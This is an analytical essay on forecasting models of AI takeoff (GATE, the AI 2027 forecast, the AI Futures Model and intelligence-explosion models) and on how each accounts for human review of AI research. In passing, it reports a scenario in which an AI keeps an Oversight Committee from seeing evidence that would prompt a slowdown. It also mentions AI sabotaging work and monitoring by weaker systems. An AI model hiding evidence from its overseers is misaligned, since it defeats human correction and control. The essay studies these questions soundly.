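Some critics think GATE leaves out too many obstacles, such as the time new technology takes to spread and the need for robots to do manual work. Some AI researchers find it too cautious because it has no software intelligence explosion. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model omits a good deal, but they worry that adding one bottleneck after another would let modelers get whatever answer they wanted. That worry is fair for arbitrary bottlenecks but less convincing for one that companies already report, as Anthropic does with code review.

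Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Almost every sector, including mining and cleaning, would have to expand at once, and there wouldn't be time to build the machines. They also object that little evidence supports the curve linking compute to automation, and that even the most pessimistic settings available produce 10% growth by 2030.

Benzell objects that research in GATE depends on the size of the economy, when it may depend on a few exceptional people. Andrey Fradkin, his co-host, thinks there is plenty of unused talent but that it's hard to persuade people to switch to AI research. If skilled reviewers are similarly hard to find, a model that turns money straight into research won't account for the shortage.

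Benzell also objects to using a single number, ρ, for how easily any task can replace any other. He expects a minority of tasks with no good substitute to hold back the economy, and review might be one of them. Erdil and colleagues concede that a constant ρ is a simplification and that the relationship between human and AI labour will probably change over time. People might move from doing the work to checking it, and a constant ρ can't represent that shift.

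Benzell would like GATE to have a control for government policy, such as "safety checks that slow down development". Erdil and colleagues suggest that users could experiment with caps on large training runs or taxes on chips. Those policies limit the amount of compute. A safety check would instead delay the use of research already paid for, and GATE has no such delay.

GATE captures human review mainly in λ, and partly in the wage bill that sets the starting level of research spending, rather than in a parameter of its own. Assuming more review means lowering λ. Because λ never changes, the model treats review the same way before and after full automation. It therefore can't show review taking up more of the research process as AI gets faster, or disappearing when AI takes over the checking.

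## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In GATE, research speeds up when the world spends more on it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) models a single AI company that immediately uses its best AI to help build the next one, and leaves out the world economy. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. They published the forecast in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario they wrote with Scott Alexander and two others, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

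The AI 2027 takeoff forecast first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, with no AI help and no extra chips. It then divides this time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. The multiplier rises as the AI gets better. By this method, more than a century of human research would take about a year.

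The forecast has no term for people checking or approving the AI's work, and it doesn't allow for a deliberate slowdown. Human researchers limit the pace only in the first stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland published a new model in December 2025, but the dispute over whether the April version ignored bottlenecks is directly relevant to human review.

### Four milestones

In the forecast, takeoff starts with the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster. The company can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher using 5% of its computing power. The superhuman coder carries out experiments but doesn't have to be good at choosing them. The superhuman AI researcher has the same advantages in speed and numbers and can do the best human researcher's whole job.

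The superintelligent AI researcher is better than the superhuman AI researcher by twice the gap between the superhuman AI researcher and a typical researcher at the company. Artificial superintelligence, the last milestone, is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and that training compute stops growing then. The table shows their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

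| Milestone | Multiplier on reaching it | Human-only time to the next | Calendar time to the next | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none at all (15% chance) | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) | November 2027 |
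| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

The 80% range for the final date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so the forecast allows for stalled progress. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the human-only times alone, because Kokotajlo and Lifland ran out of time to model uncertainty in the multipliers. As a result, no run of the simulation has something, such as human review, holding the multiplier at 10 when it should have reached 25.

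Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected a slower start, with combined medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second.

### From human years to calendar months

The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. If it depends on how much of the gap the AI has already crossed, the calendar time T is:

T = (H / m₁) · (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

In the formula, H is the human-only time, and m₁ and m₂ are the speed multipliers at the start and end of the step. Humans alone would take 19 years to go from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher. At a constant 25 times human speed, this step would take about nine months, but it takes three and a half months because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The formula also gives 0.16 years for the last step, matching the published median.

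The human-only times are rougher than this arithmetic. For the first, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what a superhuman coder might still lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing. Otherwise it may need new training environments, which would take people about two years, or environments that also use far more computing power, which would take about five. It may also need a scientific advance, which would again take about five years. One possible reason for needing an advance is that research is harder to grade than code, which can be checked with tests. Better training methods would remove this limit.

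For the second step, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that AI reaches the level of a typical OpenBrain researcher after ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and the level of the superhuman AI researcher after five more. Those five years increase the accumulated research by half. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years at the 2025 pace. The forecast's guess is that the final step is one and a half times as large as the second. By the same rule, that step takes about 80 years with median inputs and 95 in the forecast's simulation.

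These assumptions imply that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the value of the AI's labour about four times, which means r is about 4. That is well above Davidson's best guess, though Kokotajlo and Lifland place it at the high end of his calculations. They think his measure, which mostly tracks reductions in the computing power needed for the same performance, undercounts abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of computing power. They may be right, but these gains are hard to measure, and in December 2025 they added a note saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

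### Why a hundredfold gain in coding becomes fivefold

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive only the first multiplier, 5, from the daily work of a company that still depends on human researchers. They assume the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. It does little to speed up the other parts of research, which include waiting for experiments to run, discussing and analysing the results, and deciding what to try next. "Elite human scientists" still direct the research, each managing a large team of AI agents.

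Most of the gain therefore comes from using the company's chips better.

| Source of the change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Switching chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting fewer experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |

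The first row reflects how faster coding makes extra chips more useful. If a company today gave all its chips to its best team, the chips would sit idle or do minor work while the team wrote code. Going from a fifth of the chips to all of them might make that team only 1.5 times faster. If coding were almost instant, the next experiment would be ready when the last one ended, and the same increase in chips might make the team five times faster. Multiplying the five rows gives about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess. A commenter on *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, defends the forecast's general argument but expects about 3.

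Two of the rows involve checking. In one, fewer experiments go to waste, partly because the AI looks for bugs before each one starts and watches it while it runs, whereas people often leave experiments running overnight unwatched. So AI already does much of the checking at this milestone, and its checking makes research faster. The last row allows for mistakes that every copy of the AI would miss but humans might spot, since the copies "can still call on the humans". This is the closest the calculation comes to human review of the AI's work, but the AI can ask people for help without needing their approval before the work goes ahead.

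The hours that scientists spend analysing and discussing results presumably include some review as well. Those hours help keep the multiplier at 5, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how many of them are spent checking, so we can't separate review from the rest.

### When AI does all the research

At the superhuman AI researcher stage, AI does all the labour, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the new multiplier in three ways. One of them, extending the list of gains above, gives 417, which they reject as too high.

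The second method starts by imagining the company's staff working 30 times faster with the same chips. Each hour of their work then has a thirtieth of the computing power behind it. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of the normal pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier research and extrapolate to 22% with a thirtieth, so 30 times the speed yields about seven times the progress. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and nearly eight times the progress, but other guesses matter much more.)

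Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by three for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The second factor comes from eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed entirely by its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland halve that gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.5. After a deduction for the AIs' lack of diversity, the result is 26.

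The third method uses a survey from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. On average, they estimated that this would increase overall AI progress about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this figure because only about half of progress comes from software, then multiply by 2.5 again. This gives roughly 24, and they choose 25.

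The two later multipliers depend mainly on "research taste", the skill of picking good experiments and learning the right things from them. The same eight acquaintances thought the best researchers' taste was worth 3.25 times as much progress as the median researchers'. Two more jumps of that size give a combined factor of about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of eight, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a rough estimate, raises it to 2,000.

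The samples are tiny, but it matters more for human review that none of the questions covers how much of the work a person would have to approve. They cover only how the speed of research would change with faster, better or more numerous workers, or with more or fewer chips. The human-only times include some review, since researchers check one another's work, but dividing 19 years by 25 makes that checking 25 times faster along with everything else.

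### What happens to oversight

Human review fits more easily into the definition of the multiplier than into the estimates. The definition compares a leading company that uses AI "as normal" with one that isn't allowed to use AI to speed up its research on algorithms. If the first company achieves as much in one week as the second does in five, the multiplier is 5. The AI 2027 scenario calls the multiplier "all-inclusive" because it counts the time experiments take as well as the time spent thinking. Time spent waiting for approval would presumably count too, so requiring approval would lower a company's multiplier.

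But Kokotajlo and Lifland don't mention approval when they choose the numbers. Their appendix specifies which uses of AI to exclude from the comparison, how many staff to assume and how much the company's computing power may grow, but not how much of the AI's work people check.

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder is a system called Agent-3, and OpenBrain's staff do a lot of checking. People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. If this refers to a single copy and "several" means three, checking the work of all 200,000 copies that OpenBrain runs would take 600,000 people, and a staff of 3,000 could check 0.5% of it. OpenBrain has people look at a small minority of the output while weaker AI systems, including Agent-3's predecessor, monitor the rest.

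This checking doesn't delay the research, because copies of Agent-3 work on the next system during the months the safety team spends testing it. Outside evaluators get a smaller version a week before the public does, which affects the release date but not what happens inside the company.

By June 2027, the scenario's multiplier has reached ten, and OpenBrain's human researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have produced. Research would still go half as fast without the human researchers. Some staff slow the work down by micromanaging their AI teams, which AI 2027 treats as a mistake. By September, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, and people can barely follow the work.

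The scenario allows for deliberate slowing, with one ending called "race" and another called "slowdown". Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their forecast with the dates in the race ending. In a passage of the scenario quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an Oversight Committee could "slam the brakes", but the AI keeps the committee from seeing the evidence that would persuade it to do so. In a later scenario from Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The team evidently thinks that human decisions could change the date by more than a decade. But the April forecast has no setting for such a decision, so review doesn't qualify as an optional step.

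Before the superhuman AI researcher milestone, the forecast includes human review within another number. The multiplier of 5 covers part of it, along with all the other work that scientists still do, and review has less influence as the multiplier rises towards 25. After the milestone, the forecast leaves review out, so the figures of 25, 250 and 2,000 would stay the same even if OpenBrain's staff stopped all checking.

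### The Amdahl's law objection

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that the forecast oversimplifies research. Companies also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, try out new models informally and test them for safety. He expects some of this work to be harder to automate than the rest, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires nearly all of it to get faster. In the comments, he imagines 200 activities, all but ten of which AI speeds up. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can never be more than 100 times faster.

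Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this argument. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. By Amdahl's law, research could at most double in speed. But if AI picks much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double in speed even though the experiments take just as long. Newman replies that research involves many activities, and that doing something else better can't offset every delay. He also expects AI to become good at running experiments before it becomes good at choosing them.

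Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who isn't one of the scenario's authors, based his answer on how the milestones are defined. In his reading, each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold the work back. It is also 30 times faster, so even if it were no better than a person at the slowest task, it would finish that task in a thirtieth of the time. If AI still can't do some essential part of the job, the company hasn't reached the milestone. Greenblatt thinks the remaining constraint is computing power for experiments. He thinks the forecast's multipliers are too high, but that its human-only times are somewhat too long.

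Kokotajlo agreed with this reply and wrote that the analysis "stands firm". Lifland added that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at these companies now do to make AI better at AI research, probably excluding data collection. He had not put much effort into drawing the boundary.

Newman largely accepted the answer. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), he withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone. He says he might instead allow more time to reach the milestones, since their definitions are stricter than he had realised. He still finds the large multipliers hard to believe, but concedes that his intuition could be wrong.

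His later essay in Second Thoughts looks at the start of the process. He notes that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, and that progress depends on chips and data as well as talent. He concludes that a fivefold speed-up requires AI to take over far more than 80% of the work, unless it also brings other advantages such as better research taste. He also doubts that a company can find every fault through internal testing. Waymo had tested self-driving cars on real roads for years, but only after renting a car park in San Francisco did it learn that its idle cars would honk at one another at night. If faults in new AI systems also appear only in use, developers will have to wait for them to appear, and the forecast leaves little time for that.

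### Does the reply cover trust?

Greenblatt's reply holds for review that people do because AI can't yet do it well enough. If finding errors in research is the slowest task, a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better and faster at it than people.

The milestone is defined by what the AI can do, so it doesn't account for the time people spend reviewing the AI's work because they don't trust it. If the company requires a human signature, an AI reviewer can't supply it, however good it gets, and its speed doesn't help the person who has to sign. We could stretch the definition so that a system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only when the company lets it work without approval. But then the date of the milestone would depend on when the company came to trust the system, and the four-year estimate includes no time for that, because every obstacle Kokotajlo and Lifland consider there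 is a missing skill.

The discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* came close to this point. One commenter divided the work of building better models into six kinds, including safety evaluation and oversight, and suggested leaving that kind out when estimating how fast a company could improve its models internally. This is reasonable if the safety work runs alongside the research, as it does at OpenBrain, but not if a new model has to pass an evaluation before the company's own researchers may use it. Newman mentioned a possible delay between having superhuman models and using them throughout the organisation, but only as an example of what people might be overlooking, and he thought it might not matter inside a leading company.

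The argument about better experiments is stronger. Suppose people must approve every experiment and can't approve more per week than they do now. An AI that picks experiments ten times as valuable would still make ten times as much progress per approval, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the superintelligent AI researcher's taste at roughly ten times the best human's. So this kind of review wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, though it would keep the speed-up far below 250-fold. The argument also assumes that more valuable experiments take no longer to check, which seems optimistic if the reviewers can barely follow them. Better experiments also wouldn't shorten a fixed wait before each new model.

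In his Interconnects essay, Lambert doubts that companies will give AI researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of computing power when it is so scarce. The commenter who expected a threefold gain calls this argument "somewhat wild" if the AIs are making very fast progress. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance already falls between nine- and 40-fold a year, so AIs that sped this up would save more computing power than they used.

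That is a good answer for a company worried about waste, but a much weaker one for a company that suspects its AI of hiding something, because a faster system gives it more to worry about. The multipliers after full automation assume that the company hands over control anyway. It could well do so, given how much speed it would otherwise lose, but that depends on competition and how much risk the company will accept, and the forecast estimates neither.

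Newman suggests tracking how much human supervision AI needs across a broad range of research tasks. If the amount doesn't fall, he would take that as evidence that the forecast is too optimistic. A fall in supervision would be harder to interpret, because the company might have good reason to trust the AI or might just have stopped checking its work.

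## The AI Futures Model of December 2025 and its 2026 updates

In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each new kind of AI would speed up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced that forecast in December, calculates the speed-up from the supply of coders, the supply of chips and the quality of the company's research decisions. The same equations apply before and after full automation.

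The model has no term for human review. One of its developers said after the launch that a more detailed account of how people delegate coding to AI and review the results would be more accurate, but that the team hadn't finished one in time.

### Three stages

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, which here means everything involved in carrying out experiments. In the second, it acquires the research taste of the company's best researcher, so it can also choose the experiments and interpret the results. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

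| Stage | What people still do | Where their review could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Code what AI can't, and choose experiments | Checking code, if AI can't yet do it |
| Automating research taste | Choose experiments, if their taste is better than the AI's | Judging results |
| Intelligence explosion | Nothing that affects the pace | Nowhere |

Coders whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining coding tasks, much as workers do in Davidson's model. But once the AI has better taste in choosing experiments than a given researcher, it replaces that researcher, and the model uses the average taste of whoever is left. Replaced researchers don't go on to check the AI's choices.

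### From coding labour to software progress

The model divides coding into many tasks. The labour on each one, g, is the human labour plus the computing power spent on AI coders, multiplied by their efficiency. That efficiency is zero until AI can do the task and rises afterwards. A CES function combines the tasks into total coding labour, G:

G = (average of g^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The default ρ is −2, so extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Coding labour then combines with experimental compute, K, to determine how many experiments the company can run, X:

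X = [a·K^(0.65·ρ) + (1 − a)·G^(0.5·ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is about −0.155, and a sets the relative importance of chips. The exponent of 0.5 means that a hundred times as many coders are worth as much as the original coders working ten times as fast.

Software efficiency, S, then grows according to the number of experiments and the company's research taste, T:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

A higher S means more effective compute. This lets the AI do more coding tasks and improves its taste, which raises both G and T.

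In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster, because the company would run short of experimental compute. Taste has no such limit until it approaches the best that any intelligence could manage. If the company's taste is five times better, it gets five times as much out of every experiment. He therefore expects any very fast intelligence explosion to come mostly from taste.

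Whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Lifland's median values from December are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. At these values, doubling software efficiency improves taste by 19%, but research effort has to rise by 24% to keep software growing at the same rate. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before.

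In 38% of the simulations, m is larger than β, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Even without one, growing supplies of chips and better coding can speed up progress.

### Does an Automated Coder need human reviewers?

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. If a present-day company gave this AI 5% of its computing power and removed all its human coders, the company's research would go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. This is less demanding than the April 2025 forecast's superhuman coder, which has to greatly outnumber and outpace the human coders, not just replace them.

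Lifland says in the interview that people are still useful after this milestone, but that AI could replace them completely. Under the definition, a company can therefore keep human reviewers but doesn't have to. An Automated Coder must be able to find its own mistakes, or its work would fall short of the human coders' output. But the definition doesn't require the company to trust it, so people could still review its work out of distrust.

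The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) described the Automated Coder milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This wording makes trust slightly more relevant, because a company that considered unreviewed AI code too dangerous to use would keep its engineers, however capable the AI was. But most companies that insist on human review could still pass the test, because in practice they can have both engineers and AI, and they only have to prefer the AI if forced to choose.

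Both definitions concern coding staff. Researchers use taste when they judge whether a result is convincing, so in the model their checking can still matter until AI matches the best researcher. But neither group can delay the AI, because human labour adds to the AI's labour on any task that AI can do, and no equation makes the AI wait for a person to approve its code.

### Why the early speed-ups are smaller

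With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the timelines model published with AI 2027 did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to AI having a smaller effect on research before that milestone.

Part of the change corrects a mistake. In the old timelines model, if AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, software would keep growing twice as fast forever, because the model didn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Lifland gives the example of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold but would achieve very little if software were already close to its limits.

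The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before reaching the level of a superhuman coder. In that model, if a superhuman coder made research five times faster, an AI halfway there in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, would make it about 2.2 times faster. The new model's figures are lower, with about half of the difference due to a bug and the rest to an optimistic choice of method. Another year of the delay comes from including experimental compute, which the old timelines model left out.

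The new equations show why partial automation helps so little. The table gives our own rough calculation of the most AI coders could contribute at different levels of automation, however many the company ran. It uses Lifland's 15-fold ceiling and holds staff, experimental compute and research taste constant.

| Coding tasks AI can do | Maximum gain in coding labour | Maximum gain in research speed |
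|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 2.7 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | 15 times |

If checking code is among the last tasks AI learns, it partly explains the low figures in the first three rows. All the other tasks that AI can't yet do also contribute, and the model doesn't distinguish between any of these tasks.

### Settings that could imitate a review limit

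The same table gives a rough idea of how much permanent human review of code would limit the research speedup from AI coding. In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a default ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at some finite level of ability. Lowering the ceiling to 90% would represent people keeping a tenth of the coding tasks. AI coding could then make research at most 1.7 times faster, however good the AI became.

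This strictly limits coding but only weakly limits takeoff. Research taste multiplies whatever the coders achieve, so a tenfold improvement in taste would still make research ten times faster. Lowering the ceiling also means that the Automated Coder, as the model defines it, never arrives. The AI Futures Project considers even a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic, because people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI. That is a good objection if the ceiling represents ability, but it doesn't apply if people keep the tasks because they don't trust the AI.

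Thomas Kwa built a simpler version in which human labour always remains the bottleneck, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa's version has eight parameters instead of 33, and its main equation is:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. AI labour doesn't appear because Kwa assumes AI does its share so fast that the company is always waiting for people. The fraction f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

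Even so, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is mid-2032, and most of his simulations show research output rising between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. One reason is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking, from 1% to 0.1% and below. A fixed review requirement would keep that share from falling below a set level. If we cap f at 99% and use the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, automation makes research at most about 2.6 times faster, which happens to be close to the 2.7 in the table. More computing power could speed it up further. Kwa intended the model to predict when AI reaches its milestones, and he warns that takeoff could be faster than the model shows because he left out superhuman research taste.

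A company could also require people to approve every experiment. The closest the AI Futures Model comes to representing this is its 15-fold ceiling on what coding labour can achieve (the developers' 90% range is 2 to about 200). Lowering that ceiling represents the requirement poorly, because it amounts to assuming a worse shortage of experimental compute, which more chips would relieve, while more chips wouldn't increase the number of experiments people can approve.

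We can get closer by holding X constant, as if people could approve only a fixed number of experiments a month. The condition for a taste-only singularity already assumes a constant X, so in the 38% of simulations that meet it, progress would keep accelerating despite the cap, at least until taste neared its limits, provided that better experiments took no longer to approve. The cap would matter much more in the median simulation, where better taste alone can't sustain the acceleration and progress relies partly on running more experiments.

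Another option is to make AI's taste improve more slowly with effective compute. That would delay the point at which AI takes over research decisions, but it would also make the AI worse at them. By contrast, a company that kept a capable AI waiting for approval could speed up at any time by dropping the requirement.

### The takeoff forecasts and what they leave out

In December, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%. In the interview, he puts his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten years. He apparently recorded the interview before the April update, since he still gives his older dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median for the same interval was about a year and a half.

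Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model predicts, for two main reasons. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips and to the wider economy, and it doesn't allow for companies switching to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown limitations of the model would, on average, point towards a slower takeoff, but he gave these two reasons more weight.

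Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on the date of the Automated Coder. He wanted to think more about serial speed bottlenecks, among other things. These are steps that must happen one after another and take time no matter how many AI systems are working. Human approval would be one example, though he didn't mention it. The model instead assumed that experimental compute would be the bottleneck.

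### What changed in 2026

In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason for the change was rapid progress on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. None of the AI Futures Project's reasons concerned how much checking the AI's code needed.

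In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

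The forecast accounts for human review indirectly, through uplift. If engineers write code five times faster but spend half the day checking it, their overall uplift is less than fivefold. Halstead similarly notes that problems with AI systems' "epistemics and alignment", which presumably include unreliable claims and a failure to do what people intended, have already held uplift down, so the trend should reflect them. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical ability, he thinks the trend could slow once companies become "alignment bottlenecked". An extrapolation of past uplift would miss that slowdown, as well as any increase in the share of engineers' time spent on review.

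The August update simulates training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. In the December version, each software improvement made the AI more capable immediately. In the update, a company has to train a model before it benefits from better algorithms. This training time is the closest thing in the model to a fixed wait between generations, and a user could represent a mandatory evaluation by lengthening it. The AI Futures Project made the change partly to study policies that slow AI development by reducing available computing power.

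Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown serial bottlenecks would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months, because real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the model's equations do. As he measures it, takeoff ends when AI can match the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The bottleneck adjustment affects only the shortest takeoffs, so it can't change a median that is already longer than six months. He also capped takeoff in some simulations at two, five or ten years to account for automated chip research.

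### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Until August, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for people deliberately slowing AI down. The model's supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed that they didn't. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

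The update gives government intervention as an example of what the condition rules out. If a law required an outside evaluation before a company could use a new model internally, the forecast would not include the delay. The update doesn't mention voluntary review, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a company that distrusts a working model and holds it back for a month could technically have used it.

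Some human review is compatible with the condition. If an engineer can find a bug that would ruin a training run, and no AI can, then checking the code is part of the fastest way to do the research. The condition's implications are less clear when an AI might be sabotaging the work. Human checks might then be technically necessary for any progress, or they might be a precaution that a less careful company would skip. Halstead's remark about alignment suggests that he would count at least some of these problems as technical, but the update doesn't specify which ones.

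The condition makes the forecasts clearer but harder to test. If an Automated Coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence hasn't followed by 2033, the model might have overestimated how quickly AI's taste improves, or companies might have spent much of that time waiting for people to approve new systems. Only the first explanation would count against the model, and we couldn't tell from the dates alone which is right.

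Under the five treatments, the AI Futures Model includes human review in other quantities, without a separate value, until AI can do all the research. Those quantities are the human coding tasks, the researchers' taste and, since August, the measured uplift. Once AI can do all the research, the equations don't include review. Halstead's allowance for unknown bottlenecks could include some technically necessary checking by people, but he gives no separate figure for it. The August condition doesn't make review an optional step, because the model has no setting for turning it on.

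## Models of a software-driven intelligence explosion after full automation

The AI Futures Model leaves people out of the calculation once AI can do all the research. Another group of models starts at that point. Researchers use them to examine whether AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips could keep improving themselves faster and faster, or whether each improvement would be so much harder to find than the last that progress would slow.

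*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, starts from AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA), which can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Eth and Davidson conclude that progress would probably accelerate from there, and that the first such systems could create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

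These models assume that AI has taken over every research job, so none of them has a term for human review. We therefore can't infer from their results whether review would affect takeoff speed if a company kept it.

### When progress accelerates

In the research equation that Chan and colleagues use, the software level A grows at the rate g = A^(−β) · E^λ, where E is research effort. After full automation, with the number of chips fixed, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, so we can write E = k·A, where k depends on the chips. The growth rate is then:

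g = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r = λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as software improves. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. All future doublings together would take less than eight times as long as the first, although real software would reach some limit before completing them all. With λ still at 1 and β at 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

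Eth and Davidson estimate whether r is above or below 1 by comparing how fast software has been improving with how fast research effort has been growing, measured by the number of human researchers in the field. If both grow steadily, r is the doubling time of the workforce divided by the doubling time of software efficiency.

Their software figures vary a good deal by field. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, not counting gains made after the main training stage. The cost of running a language model at a given level has recently halved every 3.6 months, a figure that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on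 a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

If efficiency doubles every six months, r is above 1 provided the workforce takes longer than six months to double. If the workforce doubled every year, r would be 2. With the 16-month figure for image recognition, the same workforce growth would give an r of 0.75. Eth and Davidson think the evidence favours a value above 1, and like Kokotajlo and Lifland, they think efficiency figures miss new capabilities. But the calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers, even though the computing power available for their experiments was also growing.

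### From the condition to a forecast

An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but r alone doesn't determine how far or how fast. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), using the initial speed-up from ASARA, the value of r, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes values below 1, so some of their simulated explosions fizzle out. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

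Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model other sectors as well as software. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, a condition similar to one that Cunningham and colleagues use. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth tends to infinity, within six years.

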